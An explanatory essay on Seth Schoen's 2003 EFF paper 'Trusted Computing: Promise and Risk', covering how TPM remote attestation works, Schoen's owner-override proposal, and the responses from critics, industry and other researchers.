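# Seth Schoen's "Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk" and the owner override proposal

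## What the 2003 paper praised in trusted computing and what it objected to

Trusted computing is a family of hardware and software designs that let a computer protect secrets and prove to others what software it is running. In October 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group, published Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, an analysis of the industry's plans to build such designs into ordinary personal computers. Schoen, the EFF's staff technologist, accepted nearly all of the plans. He objected to remote attestation, in which the computer gives another party a hardware-signed report of what software it is running. He proposed to fix it with owner override, which would let the machine's owner decide what the report contained.

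The plans came from two projects. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), had written specifications for a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip holds cryptographic keys, records what software the machine loads and signs reports of that record. By October 2002 IBM had been selling desktops and laptops with a forerunner of the chip for more than two years, according to *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford 2002), an IBM researcher's rebuttal of the critics. On 8 April 2003 Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, AMD and others announced the TCPA's successor, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which planned to adopt the existing specifications and invited all 200 TCPA members to join (Fisher 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*).

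Microsoft ran the other project, a security architecture for Windows that it announced in June 2002 under the code name Palladium. Critics replied that the system could limit people's control of their own PCs and extend Microsoft's monopoly. Microsoft later renamed it Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), as IT World Canada reported in *Microsoft drops 'Palladium' code name*. Microsoft expected the next version of the TPM to serve as NGSCB's security chip. Schoen treated the two projects as one architecture because both included remote attestation.

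The companies had briefed Schoen on their designs as an outside analyst, and security experts had checked his paper before it appeared, according to a colleague's notice that Udhay Shankar N (2003) reposted in *Seth Schoen posts paper on "trusted computing"*. In a separate article for Linux Journal, *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen called the basic rationale of the TCPA design correct, because PCs lacked hardware that would improve their security.

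### Four features and the attacks they stop

Schoen followed Microsoft in dividing the architecture into four features, each with its own security purpose.

Memory curtaining is hardware-enforced isolation between running programs. On an ordinary PC, malicious code can often read or alter another program's memory, and an intruder who controls the operating system can read everything. Even the operating system cannot access curtained memory. Schoen conceded that programmers could achieve much the same isolation in software, but only by rewriting operating systems, device drivers and perhaps applications.

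Secure input and output protects the path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen. It stops keyloggers from recording what a person types and screen-grabbers from recording what the screen displays. It also lets a program determine whether its input comes from a person at the machine or from software imitating one.

Sealed storage is encryption that only the same software on the same machine can undo. Without it, computers kept their encryption keys on the same disk as the documents those keys protected, a weakness Schoen compared to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. England, Lampson and colleagues describe Microsoft's version in *A Trusted Open Platform*. A program passes a secret to a function named Seal and specifies which program may read it later, identifying that program by a cryptographic hash of its code (a short fingerprint that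 changes if the code changes at all). When a program later calls Unseal, the system compares hashes and returns either the secret or an error.

Schoen's example is a private diary. A short password protects it poorly, since anyone who copies the file can try every possibility, and a tampered editor could leak the text or the password. A worm like SirCam, which mailed files from infected computers to strangers, could also send out the diary. If the diary is sealed, the worm can still send it, but the recipient cannot decrypt it. If an intruder alters the editor, the editor's hash changes and it can no longer open the diary. Curtaining and secure input protect the text while the diary is open.

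Remote attestation is meant to detect when software has been replaced. If a virus has altered a program, the owner should be able to find out, and so should anyone about to send the machine something confidential. Schoen called it the most revolutionary of the four features and agreed that it was useful.

### What the hardware would not do

Much of the public criticism in 2002 and 2003 had a different target. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson 2003), the best-known attack on the technology, described a system that would check a PC's components against an approved list, require signatures on its software and lock out unlicensed programs. Safford had already replied to an earlier edition that the TPM executes nothing. It only responds to requests, and the approved lists and revocation lists appear nowhere in the TCPA specifications.

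Schoen sided with the engineers on this point. He wrote that nothing in the TCG specifications required a PC to refuse any program, and that the security model gave no reason for it to do so. Once the hardware keeps programs from interfering with one another, a harmful program can run without endangering the others. A ban would also require someone to decide which software was bad, which he thought a daunting task. He rejected the belief that the hardware would work only with Windows, since IBM researchers had published free software that ran a TPM under Linux. He also found no built-in mechanism for spying on users. Microsoft (2003) denied the same claims in a technical FAQ that July, but added that developers could write programs that required a signed licence to run.

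The designers deliberately chose an open platform. England and colleagues contrasted it with games consoles and set-top boxes, which gain security by refusing unknown software. Their platform runs any software but identifies what it runs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) likewise allows a platform to enter any state, including insecure ones, but not to "lie" about which states it has been in. Schoen's objection begins with this ban on lying, because truthful reports let others refuse to deal with a computer based on the software it runs.

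### How attestation works

The procedure begins when the computer starts. Before each piece of software takes control, the piece already running computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The measurement identifies the software but does not indicate whether the software is good or bad. For this reason, Windows architect Bryan Willman, in a May 2003 interview with Microsoft (2003), compared attestation to the work of a notary, who verifies a signature and has no opinion of the document.

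The TPM keeps the measurements in a Platform Configuration Register (PCR). Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, SHA-1 in the chips of that time, which reduces any input to 160 bits. The symbol || means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register returns to a fixed starting value when the machine restarts. Loading a boot loader with hash m₁ and then an operating system with hash m₂ therefore leaves H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) in the register, and loading them in the opposite order would leave a different value, so one short value represents the whole sequence. Anyone who knows the sequence can recompute the value, but forcing the register to a chosen value would require breaking the hash function, as Segall explains in the teaching slides *Authentication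 and Attestation*.

The report itself takes a short exchange of messages with the verifier, the party that asks for an attestation and decides what to do on the strength of it. Sailer and colleagues (2004), in *Integrity Challenge Mechanism*, give the steps:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number of 160 bits.
2. The TPM signs that number together with the PCR value, using a private key that never leaves the chip unencrypted.
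3. The computer returns the signature with a full list of the measurements behind the PCR value.
4. The verifier checks a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, then checks the signature and the random number.
5. The verifier runs the list through the extend formula, confirms that the result equals the signed value, and compares the entries with a list of software it approves.

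The random number has to be unpredictable and never repeated. Otherwise, the computer could answer with a report made earlier, when it was running acceptable software.

Suppose a bank accepts only browser A, and a customer prefers browser B. Let P be the register's value once the customer's operating system has loaded, and let a and b be the hashes of the two browsers. The bank expects the register to hold H(P || a), but it holds H(P || b). If the customer's computer sends an accurate list, the bank finds b on it and refuses. If the list names a instead, the bank computes H(P || a), which does not match the signed value. Reusing a report from when the customer ran browser A fails because it contains the wrong random number, and forging a signature fails because it lacks the certificate.

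In the comments under LWN's *The EFF's report on trusted computing*, one reader proposed getting around the check by decompiling the approved browser and extracting its key. Another replied that the key is in the chip, not the browser. Emulating the whole machine in software would also fail, because the emulator has no genuine TPM to sign its report. The customer can still decline to send a report, but the bank then declines to serve them.

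In 2003 the same customer could easily get around such a requirement. Schoen pointed out that some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and that people with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer, so they didn't have to switch.

### The objection

Schoen headed this part of his paper with the claim that third-party uncertainty about a computer's software "is normally a feature, not a bug". The argument behind it has four premises:

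1. Verifiers have no reliable way to learn what software a machine is running.
2. Without that knowledge they cannot compel its owner to run the software they prefer.
3. Attestation supplies the knowledge, because the owner can withhold a report but cannot falsify one.
4. Verifiers and owners often want different things.

Attestation therefore gives verifiers a way to enforce their wishes against owners. "Owner" here means the person or organisation with ultimate authority over the machine, so an employer owns the computer on an employee's desk. We can call the property in the third premise owner-proof attestation.

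The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which needs a further condition. Opposed interests do little harm if the owner can take their business elsewhere, so the argument is strongest where the verifier has market power, as Schoen himself said of websites. EFF (2004) later warned in comments to the TCG of both a shift in the balance of power within the PC and new threats to competition and interoperability. The third premise was also a forecast in 2003. Safford noted that IBM had never recorded the keys a stranger would need to recognise one of its chips as genuine, because no customer had asked.

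Schoen's deeper objection was to the threat model, which defines the attackers a security measure is meant to stop. He thought the industry was deliberately supporting threat models that count the owner as an attacker, and that this was rare in the history of computer security and left out of the public case for the technology. The engineers disagreed. Safford wrote that TCPA protected the user's data from external attack, "not from attack by the owner", and that the chips had no special defences against someone who probed the hardware. Microsoft likewise said that NGSCB was not meant to withstand hardware attacks by the person in control of the machine.

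Both accounts can be true, because they concern different acts. The threat model excluded an owner with laboratory equipment but, intentionally or not, included one who merely installed another program, because a measurement does not show whether the owner consented to a change. Whether a virus altered the browser or the owner chose a different one, the verifier receives hashes that are not on its list. Hardware tampering is not much of a remedy for ordinary owners either. When a reader of Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post welcoming Schoen's paper, predicted that hobbyists would soon sell modifications to forge any report, another replied that hardware attacks cost far more than software ones, and that people should not have to attack their own computers to correct their behaviour.

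### Browsers, file servers and films

The clearest evidence for the first two premises comes from October 2001, when Microsoft's web portal MSN turned away people who used rival browsers and told them to get Microsoft's products. The Associated Press, in *MSN Portal Blocks Alternative Browsers* (2001), named Opera, Mozilla and Amaya among the browsers affected; Opera alone had more than two million active users. Microsoft said these browsers did not support web standards closely enough, according to Pinsent Masons' *MSN blocks browsers from homepage*. But a small browser named OmniWeb, which identified itself as Internet Explorer by default, got in and displayed the site accurately, according to MacTech's *Microsoft blocks some browsers from new MSN* (2001). At least in OmniWeb's case, access depended on the name the browser gave rather than on its abilities.

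If attestation had been routine, OmniWeb would have stayed locked out of MSN. The case is a little less clear-cut than Schoen made it, though, because complaints also helped restore access. Microsoft reversed the policy within days, so impersonating another browser was mainly useful until then and on the pages that remained blocked. On 4 November, A List Apart found that some MSN pages still shut out Opera when it identified itself as Opera.

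Attestation would have been a greater threat to Samba, the free file server. Its developers studied the protocol Windows computers use to share files and wrote a compatible program, so an office could replace a Windows server without changing the Windows machines connected to it. They needed no permission, because a Windows client could not distinguish Samba from a Windows server. If clients required an attestation from every server, Microsoft could exclude Samba permanently or license the right to connect. Schoen saw the same prospect for instant messaging, where companies' repeated attempts to block rival programs had caused only temporary disruption. He also described how a business could be trapped when moving its records to a new system, because the old system could reject requests from any program but its publisher's.

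All this depended on what Microsoft chose to do, and in the short run it did not happen. Schoen reported from a Microsoft conference in 2005 that NGSCB was late and that Longhorn, the next version of Windows, would not support remote attestation. The Samba case still shows that remote attestation would have enabled Microsoft to do it.

Digital rights management (DRM), the enforcement of a publisher's terms on a customer's machine, was the use that most alarmed the public. Anderson held that it was the original motive for trusted computing. He imagined Disney's server releasing *Snow White* only to a player whose author had agreed to Disney's conditions, which might include a charge of a dollar per viewing. Schoen considered DRM one use among several. All four features help enforce it. Curtaining and secure output keep the decrypted film from being copied, and sealed storage ties the stored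 file to the approved player. But he called attestation the linchpin, because unless the server can verify which player is making the request, a customer can request the film with a program that ignores the restrictions, and the other protections don't apply.

Microsoft came close to conceding the point in its own FAQ. NGSCB "is not DRM", the company wrote, yet it enables DRM-style enforcement, and Microsoft defined DRM systems as ones that hold to accepted terms even if the owner later tries to subvert them. Safford thought DRM was stupid, but he also thought that condemning a security chip because it could support DRM was no better than banning encryption because terrorists use it. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects the chip altogether, but a weaker one to Schoen, who wanted to keep the chip and change one function.

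### Sealed storage or attestation?

*EFF Report on Trusted Computing*, posted on the unsigned blog Unlimited Freedom on 6 October 2003, was an early criticism of Schoen's paper. It praised Schoen for refusing to repeat what it called lies about the technology, but accused him of blaming the wrong feature for lock-in. It argued that sealed storage locks customers in, because it lets a program encrypt data so that no competitor can read it. Schoen had approved of sealed storage, but the post argued that if lock-in is the worry, "sealed storage has to go as well".

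Schoen wrote that attestation is responsible for lock-in and that sealed storage "can exacerbate things". He put more blame on attestation because, as he also argued about DRM, it controls who receives the data to begin with. That seems right when a song or a company record comes from someone else's server, because if the server cannot identify the program requesting the data, the computer's owner can fetch it with software that doesn't seal it.

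The argument is less convincing for files people create themselves. A word processor can seal each letter to the program's own hash as the owner types it, without a server, and a rival word processor will then get an error. England and colleagues left the rules for exporting data to the makers of operating systems and applications, so the owner would depend on the publisher's goodwill. Schoen could answer that without attestation a program cannot tell whether it has been altered or is running in an emulator, so the owner can stop it from truly sealing anything. But the owner would have to think of that before the letters accumulated, and few would. Unlimited Freedom is more convincing on home-made files. Schoen himself sometimes distinguished less sharply between remote attestation and sealed storage. In eWeek's *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* he attributed outsiders' control of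 a machine to both together.

The blog Unlimited Freedom also disputed Schoen's baseline, because he wrote as if every service would exist without attestation and attestation could only add conditions. The blog replied that some services are uneconomic until providers can protect their data on other people's machines, so the proper comparison is between a world with attestation and more services and a world without it and fewer. On this view, lock-in is an ordinary drawback that people accept in exchange for a service. The blog compared it to going on holiday, where one can eat only at the local restaurants.

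The baseline argument is sound for services that do not yet exist, and one of Microsoft's examples shows that consumers might want some of them. Willman described a shopper who sends an address to a company and can be sure that its software will print a label and then delete the address. Here the consumer is the verifier, and the company's computer must report truthfully. The argument does not hold for MSN, the banks or Samba, because people already had those services on better terms. The holiday comparison assumes that the traveller knows the restrictions before leaving, but Schoen's list of abuses included forced upgrades and a program that fetches a list of banned documents and then will not display them, and both can affect owners long after they have paid.

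## Owner override: how it would work and what it would give up

The idea of owner override was a year old when Schoen's paper appeared. It began as a way for owners to reach data locked on their own machines, but by then it had become a way to control what their machines report in an attestation.

### From locked data to false reports

In October 2002 the EFF met engineers from the TCPA and Intel, who asked how a redesign could make trusted computing mainly a tool for users rather than for Hollywood or Microsoft. Schoen's answer, printed in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, was that owners should be able to override policies they consider disadvantageous, such as a rule that stops them from reading data in sealed storage. The designs already included the necessary mechanism, a "physical presence indication", which shows that a command came from a physical action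 at the machine and not from software. The engineers wanted it so that malicious code could not impersonate the user. Schoen saw no obstacle to extending it to policies in general, and noted that owners of existing PCs could already override anything.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the idea in CITP's *Schoen: Palladium Can Have an "Owner Override"* but objected that people other than the owner often have physical access to a machine. Anyone with that access, including a burglar, could press the override button.

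The October 2003 paper required both the owner's credentials and physical presence. This answers Felten's objection, because a virus that has stolen the owner's password cannot perform a physical action, and a visitor at the machine does not know the password. The paper also applied the override to attestation instead of sealed data, so the owner could have the machine report whatever she chose about its operating system, applications and drivers.

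Schoen gave the most exact version of owner override in his December 2003 Linux Journal article. He proposed that the owner, when physically present, could force the TPM to generate an attestation as if the PCRs held values of the owner's choice. Read literally, this changes only the signed report and leaves the true contents of the registers in place. If a word processor has sealed an owner's letters, the override doesn't directly help her open them in a rival program, because that program still fails the test for unsealing them. The version Schoen proposed in 2002 would have released the letters.

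### The bank's customer, with an override

Take again the bank that accepts only browser A and therefore expects the register to hold H(P || a).

Suppose a virus alters browser A, changing the browser's hash to v. The register then holds H(P || v). The customer doesn't know about the virus and so has no reason to use the override, and the virus cannot use it itself. The bank receives a true report, finds v on the list and refuses, as it would if owner override did not exist.

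Now suppose the customer replaces A with B. The register holds H(P || b), but the customer enters the owner's credentials at the machine and tells the TPM to report H(P || a). The TPM signs that value together with the bank's random number, and the computer sends a list that names a. All the bank's checks succeed because the key is genuine and the number is fresh, so the bank lets the customer in.

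If an employee installs B on a company's computer, the machine reports b, because the employee is at the keyboard but lacks the company's credentials. Both the bank and the company's own network can then refuse it. Schoen intended that corporations could still use attestation to control the software on their desktops.

Without an override, a valid report of browser A proves that the machine was running browser A. With an override, the owner could also have chosen to report browser A while running something else. Schoen described this as the difference between detecting any change and detecting only changes made without the owner's knowledge.

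That description is slightly too favorable. Suppose the customer has switched to B, and a virus then alters B. The customer knows only about the switch and orders the same false report as before, so the bank sees nothing wrong. People therefore lose the warning while they use the override.

Kursawe and Stüble (2003), in *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*, proposed a design that avoids this. The owner registers a substitution instead of dictating a report, and the TPM replaces one value with another only when it has measured the first. If the owner has told the TPM to replace H(P || b) with H(P || a), an intact copy of B produces the report the bank wants. An infected copy produces a value with no registered replacement, so the bank receives that value unchanged.

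### Whose machine signed the report?

Schoen found a more serious difficulty himself. In a message to a cryptography mailing list on 31 December, Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, described an attacker who has already infected a customer's computer and redirected its connection to the attacker's own machine. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The bank asks for an attestation and sends a random number, which the attacker passes on to the customer's computer.
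2. The customer has no reason to lie to the bank, so the computer returns a true report that shows the infection.
3. The attacker discards that report and uses owner override on the attacking machine to sign a false one, with the bank's random number and the values of a clean computer.
4. The bank accepts the report and agrees an encryption key with the attacker, believing that it is dealing with the customer's clean machine.

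Without override, the attack fails at the third step because the attacker's TPM would report the interception software. With override, the manufacturer's certificate is no longer enough, because it shows only that some genuine TPM signed the report. The bank must also confirm through a separate channel that the TPM was the customer's. A company's IT manager can record each machine's key before handing the machine out, but a bank would have to do something similar for every customer. Schoen was not sure that anyone could avoid this extra work, and thought it might make attestation less useful for some purposes. He was prepared to regard it as a legitimate trade-off for chips that nobody can use against their owners.

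Owners could also be tricked into using the override, for example by a fraudster who telephones and explains which keys to press. LWN found it hard to imagine ordinary users learning to perform overrides safely, and some manufacturers told Schoen that they saw no easy way to make the function both usable and resistant to trickery. Kursawe and Stüble insisted that nobody should be able to talk an inexperienced user into enabling substitution, but did not explain how to prevent it. Schoen conceded that the problem probably had no technical solution, because a machine cannot give its owner total control and also stop the owner from being fooled, and any restrictions that protect owners from their own mistakes can also serve someone else's interests against them.

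### What Schoen was willing to lose

The 2003 paper compared three kinds of PC. In substance, the comparison was this:

| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with owner override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote party can detect changes the owner does not know about | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| Third parties can enforce DRM, lock-in or forced upgrades against the owner | With difficulty, if at all | Yes | With difficulty, if at all |
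| Competing programs can work together | Normally | Only if the verifier approves | Normally |
| An organisation can enforce rules on its members | Less effectively | Yes | Yes, on computers it owns |
| Game servers and distributed computing projects can prevent cheating | No | Yes | No |
| Security rules can protect users from their own mistakes | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
| Owners get any benefits that strong DRM might bring them | No | Yes | No |

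Schoen conceded that owner override would give up some benefits of attestation, particularly protection against cheating in network games and distributed computing. A network game often sends a player's computer information that the player is not supposed to see, and a modified program can display it. Attestation would let the server exclude modified programs, but override would let a cheater make the computer report that it was running the official one. Similarly, a dishonest volunteer could send invented results to SETI@home, which divided a large computation among volunteers' PCs. Schoen noted that in 2003 people usually could not control what an adversary did with data sent to the adversary's computer. Override would preserve that limit, disappointing developers who wanted to trust remote computers without trusting their owners. He thought the tradeoff worthwhile because override would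 not take away anything a PC could already do.

Ordinary users would also lose out when they are the ones verifying someone else's computer. Schoen (2003) himself gave examples that December in *example: secure computing kernel needed*. An anonymous remailer, which forwards email without revealing the sender, could prove that it was running the official software and not a version modified to expose people. Apple could prove that it could not read the files customers kept on its online storage service. With an override, the remailer's operator or Apple could make its computers send a false report whenever it liked.

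How much users would lose depends on whether they could have obtained such reports. The Boing Boing post questions this, because its writer most wanted to protect his data from people he could not compel to accept his terms, such as tax officials and hospital administrators. That seems right for hospitals but less convincing for a remailer, which needs users and might offer proof to attract them. Schoen added that the hardware of the time did not make it expensive for a service provider to falsify a report, so override would not yet have caused this loss in 2003.

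### Giving the owner the key

In October 2004 the EFF proposed two other ways to achieve the same result, based on a suggestion that Schoen (2004) credited to Nikita Borisov in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*. Under "owner gets key", the TPM gives its owner a copy of the private key it uses to sign attestations. Under "owner generates key", the owner creates the key pair outside the TPM and loads a copy into it. Either way, the owner can sign any set of PCR values on any computer. Because a verifier cannot distinguish the result from the TPM's own signature, the verifier has to trust the owner as well as the chip.

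These schemes were attractive because they need less new engineering than owner override, which Schoen acknowledged would require user-interface research that nobody had done. The disadvantage of these schemes is that a copy of the key exists outside the chip, and anyone who steals it can sign false reports without going near the machine. Leichter (2003), a contributor to the same mailing-list thread, suggested that a prudent owner would generate several key pairs and lock the spares in a safe. The Linux Journal version has no key to steal, but the owner has to be at the machine.

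Each TPM comes with an endorsement key, which its vendor certifies and which identifies the chip as genuine. In a related proposal, Kursawe and Stüble suggested letting owners replace this key with one of their own. A company could then certify its own machines for its own network, but a film seller could no longer verify the configuration of a customer's PC. Their proposal also covered sealed data, which the December 2003 version of owner override did not change. An owner could choose to know the storage root key, which protects everything the TPM seals, and could then decrypt sealed data without the TPM's help. The machine's measurements would show that choice, so providers could still tell such machines from others.

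### A sealed copy of the truth

To protect the bank, Kursawe and Stüble added a safeguard to their substitution scheme. Along with the substituted values, the TPM would send the true ones, encrypted with a key belonging to the TPM's vendor. The bank could not read them, so it could not turn away a customer who used browser B. But if money disappeared and the customer took the bank to court, the vendor or the court could decrypt the true values to find out which browser the customer had used.

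The TPM would have to attach encrypted values to every report, accurate or not, because otherwise their presence would reveal the substitution. The encryption would also have to be randomized, or the bank could encrypt the values of well-known browsers with the vendor's public key and look for a match. And customers would have to trust the vendor not to read their configurations for other purposes.

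In *Owner Override III*, Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar, compared the scheme to what lawyers call a change from a property rule to a liability rule. The bank loses its right to refuse the customer but does not have to pay for the customer's choice of browser. Bechtold found the idea interesting but doubted that evidence after the fact would always be enough, since some providers will offer a service only if they know the configuration beforehand.

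The bank is close to the ideal case, because the customer who wants compensation has to come forward, and the loss is a sum of money. A film studio would first have to discover who copied the film. A game server's operator would learn about the cheating after the match. A Windows client that connects to a Samba server suffers no damage for which Microsoft could seek compensation, so there the scheme would protect competition and do little harm to anyone with a legitimate complaint.

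### Does override make attestation useless?

The blog Unlimited Freedom argued that letting owners falsify attestation reports was like fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and that the EFF would do better to ask for attestation to be removed altogether. The blog also complained, fairly, that Schoen's paper was vague about what attestation would still be good for.

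Only the owner can falsify the report, and the owner is often the person who wants to read it. The comparison with certificates leaves this out. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point in the mailing-list thread (Wagner 2003, *example: secure computing kernel needed*). He distinguished owner-directed attestation, which convinces the owner of what a machine is running, from third-party-directed attestation, which convinces outsiders. He wrote that owner override converts the third-party kind into the owner-directed kind. An administrator who checks a room full of servers before trusting them with files needs only the owner-directed kind, and has no motive to deceive herself. Wagner found that the same held for public kiosks and for company PCs on which users might have installed spyware.

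He was less persuasive about a consumer who wants to check a company's server. He asked why you would send sensitive data to administrators you do not trust. But people often have to, and the remailer's users would like proof because they do not know the operator.

Leichter raised a harder case, in which several developers share a machine that holds the master copy of some security software. Each wants to know that nobody, including the other developers, has tampered with it. If they all share one attestation key, any of them can alter the machine and forge an attestation that it is unaltered. Giving each developer a separate key solves this, but the owners could then be made to issue one to Virgin Records too. Wagner (2004) replied that such a machine has an administrator, whom he called Linus. He argued that Linus's key is enough if the developers trust him, and that attestation can't protect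 them if they don't.

Schoen sided with Wagner but saw a gap in this reply. In a message quoted by Leichter (2004), he wrote that the developers might distrust Linus but trust the manufacturer, if it had made tampering with the device cost millions of dollars. Such devices already existed, and one speaker had described using them for servers kept in other people's buildings. Schoen was glad that the ordinary PC was not built this way. Wagner accepted that third-party attestation had some uses but thought they were in the minority.

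Owner override therefore makes attestation useless when the verifier distrusts the owner but trusts the hardware. Attestation remains useful when the verifier is the owner, or trusts the owner and knows which TPM is the owner's. The bank is an intermediate case, because it can rely on customers to want thieves kept out of their accounts but perhaps not to choose a safe browser.

Schoen later showed that the blog's own remedy would still let owners check their machines' software. One option in the 2004 comments was to remove attestation and rely on sealed storage. The owner starts the machine from a trusted disc and seals a secret to that configuration. The machine can later prove that its software is unchanged by using the secret to answer a challenge, because the TPM unseals the secret only for that configuration. Only the owner knows what each secret stands for, so outsiders learn nothing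 unless they trust the owner. This is Wagner's owner-directed attestation without an attestation feature, and it suggests that override was not strictly necessary, as the blog had said.

### Too little, too much and perhaps unlawful

In *Owner Override*, Bechtold raised three objections. One was that override might block too little, because a provider could refuse any program that lacked a certain secret, and sealed storage could keep that secret inside the approved program. A skilled owner could get around this by using the override when the provider first delivers the secret and receiving it with a different program. But if the secret arrives inside the approved program, extracting it takes more work, and Bechtold doubted that average users would manage it. The objection is strong against the December 2003 version, which leaves sealing intact, but much weaker against the 2002 version or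 if the owner knows the storage root key.

Bechtold also thought that override blocked too much. It would end the use of trusted computing for DRM, which he criticized but did not want to rule out entirely. Services that have to guard against malicious users could no longer use trusted computing for that either, and his *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* gives distributed computing as an example. Schoen had conceded that override would prevent these uses. They disagreed about whether the loss mattered, and the answer depends on how many valuable services have to rely on a computer without trusting its owner.

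In 2004 Schoen looked for a way to keep a few of these services with what he called slow attestations, which would be true but take a lot of computation to check. The TPM might add a random number to the PCR values before signing them and keep that number secret, so that the verifier had to try numbers until the signature matched. A company could do this for a handful of business partners, but a website could not do it for millions of visitors. Because a large firm could divide the search among many computers, Schoen preferred puzzles that a computer has to solve in sequence. But a film service needs only one check per sale, so to deter it, solving the puzzle would have to cost more than the sale was worth.

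Bechtold's remaining objection was that using an override might sometimes be illegal under criminal law or under laws against circumventing copy protection, such as the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and the European Copyright Directive. Those laws are more likely to apply to a false report used to obtain a film than to one used to open a bank's website. Schoen also raised the DMCA in the comments at Princeton CITP, replying to people who thought hardware modifications would make an official override unnecessary. He wrote that modifications would be expensive, that someone could plausibly claim that distributing them violated the DMCA, and that the threat alone would deter some people from helping owners. Manufacturers could also make later chips harder to modify. If the specification included an override, owners would not have to find someone to supply a modification, but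 on Bechtold's reading, using the override might still be illegal.

Bechtold suggested keeping the reports accurate and regulating their use instead. A provider could refuse a computer for security reasons, but not to exclude a competitor whose software was just as safe. For example, AOL would not be allowed to block Yahoo's program from its instant messaging service. He cited as a precedent the American antitrust settlement with Microsoft, which let the company withhold technical information about its security technologies, but not merely to prevent competition.

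Such a rule would preserve the services that override destroys, because a game server or a remailer's users would still receive true reports from people they distrust. But owners would depend on a regulator instead of their own machines. Bechtold doubted that the United States would adopt the rule soon. He also expected companies to present anti-competitive refusals as security measures, a danger the court in the Microsoft case had noticed too. He did not choose between the two approaches. The MSN affair suggests how hard enforcement could be, because with true reports Microsoft would have kept OmniWeb out and its technical excuse would have gone untested.

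## The industry's answer: voluntary use and good-practice rules

The companies building trusted computing also promised to keep owners in control, but in a narrower sense than Schoen meant. Intel and the TCG offered owners control over whether the machine sends an attestation report, while Schoen asked for control over what the report contains.

### Whether to attest and what to attest to

Intel was developing LaGrande Technology (LT), a set of hardware features that included attestation, sealed storage and protected memory. Intel set out its promises to owners in a draft for public comment, *LaGrande Technology Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control* (2003). PCs would be sold with LT off unless the buyer asked for it to be on, and software could not switch it on without the owner's consent. Owners could refuse attestation for a single transaction, or refuse it altogether and still use features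 such as stronger file encryption. They could see everything the machine sent in an attestation.

The TCG took the same position. In June 2004, Wiseman, an Intel security architect, told a US government advisory board that the platform's owner controls the TPM, because the owner has to opt in, can turn the chip on and off, and controls the use of its keys (Wiseman, 2004, *TCG Update for ISPAB*). Wiseman also told the board that a network service could restrict access to approved platforms and software.

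Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, contrasted two commands, "attest!" and "attest to the following PCR values". Intel's policy gave owners only the first. He wrote that nobody would say a buyer has reasonable control of a computer merely because she can decide whether to turn it on. Intel had promised control "to the degree feasible", but he noted that people would disagree about what was feasible. A company using LT internally might be happy to let owners choose the content of a report, while a commercial service provider might deplore it.

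Under Intel's policy, the bank's customer from the earlier example can see that her machine is about to report that she is using browser B, and she can stop it, but she still can't get into her account.

Schoen also doubted that owners would see as much as Intel promised. A spyware program could use attestation to set up an encrypted connection to its developer, with a key that no other software on the machine could read. The owner would know that the program was sending data but not what the data contained. If she blocked the connection, the program could stop working. On an ordinary PC, researchers can take such a program apart and read what it sends.

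### The secret ballot

Schoen's main reply to the opt-in promise drew on the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that the mandatory secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so nobody can intimidate them. An employer can threaten to sack people who vote the wrong way, but everyone knows that the employer can't tell who did.

In 2003, a website could not penalise PC owners for not disclosing their software, because they had no convincing way to tell it what they were running. Attestation gives them one, so a website can penalise those who don't use it. Once enough other people opt in, someone who never does can lose access to services she already uses. In a January 2000 white paper that Schoen quoted, the TCPA itself had described a service provider checking a customer's platform before delivering content. The same paper set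 the goal of putting hardware-based trust in every PC.

Making attestation optional doesn't solve the problem, as the comparison with the secret ballot shows. If voters could choose to take home a signed copy of their ballot, employers could demand the copy and assume the worst of anyone who didn't have one. Secrecy protects voters because none of them can waive it. Owner override would protect computer owners in the same way, since even an owner who never used it could no longer prove to a stranger that her attestation report was true.

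The comparison is weaker on the verifier's side. An employer has no legitimate interest in how its staff vote, but a bank that refunds stolen money has a reason to care about its customers' software. The TCG went further in a 2004 draft of its good-practice principles, suggesting that a bank "that did not insist on remote attestation might not stay solvent for long". Schoen replied that no bank insisted on it at the time, and that the recent rise in phishing had not led to any widely publicised bank failures. He expected customers to adopt the technology willingly if it served them, as they had often done with other security measures. His reply refutes the claim about solvency, though a bank might still reduce its losses by requiring attestation.

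### Who pays for compatibility

In his 2004 comments to the TCG, Schoen added an economic argument that does not depend on anyone wanting to exclude a rival. A verifier that accepts software by its measurement has to decide whether each new program is acceptable. Schoen thought showing that a new platform is as secure as the old one might cost millions of dollars. Developers would spend that money on the most common platforms first. Rare platforms would then work with fewer services, lose users and become even less worth checking.

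Without attestation, people who want a rare platform to work with a common one can do the work themselves, either by following a published standard or by studying the other program's behaviour, as Samba's developers did at their own expense. With attestation, their work is useless until someone on the other side, who has the least reason to spend the money, pays to examine and approve the result.

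Schoen's example was Netrek, an old open-source multiplayer game. Its developers wanted other people to write compatible programs but also wanted to keep out programs modified for cheating. They had long used a software check under which servers admitted only approved, or "blessed", versions. Anyone could change the source code, but a changed program could not join those games until somebody had examined and approved it. Schoen argued that checking a program's identity can keep out compatible software even when the source code is open and nobody set out to limit compatibility. He acknowledged that the Netrek check was not very robust, but wrote that the same point would apply if the developers rebuilt it on a TPM.

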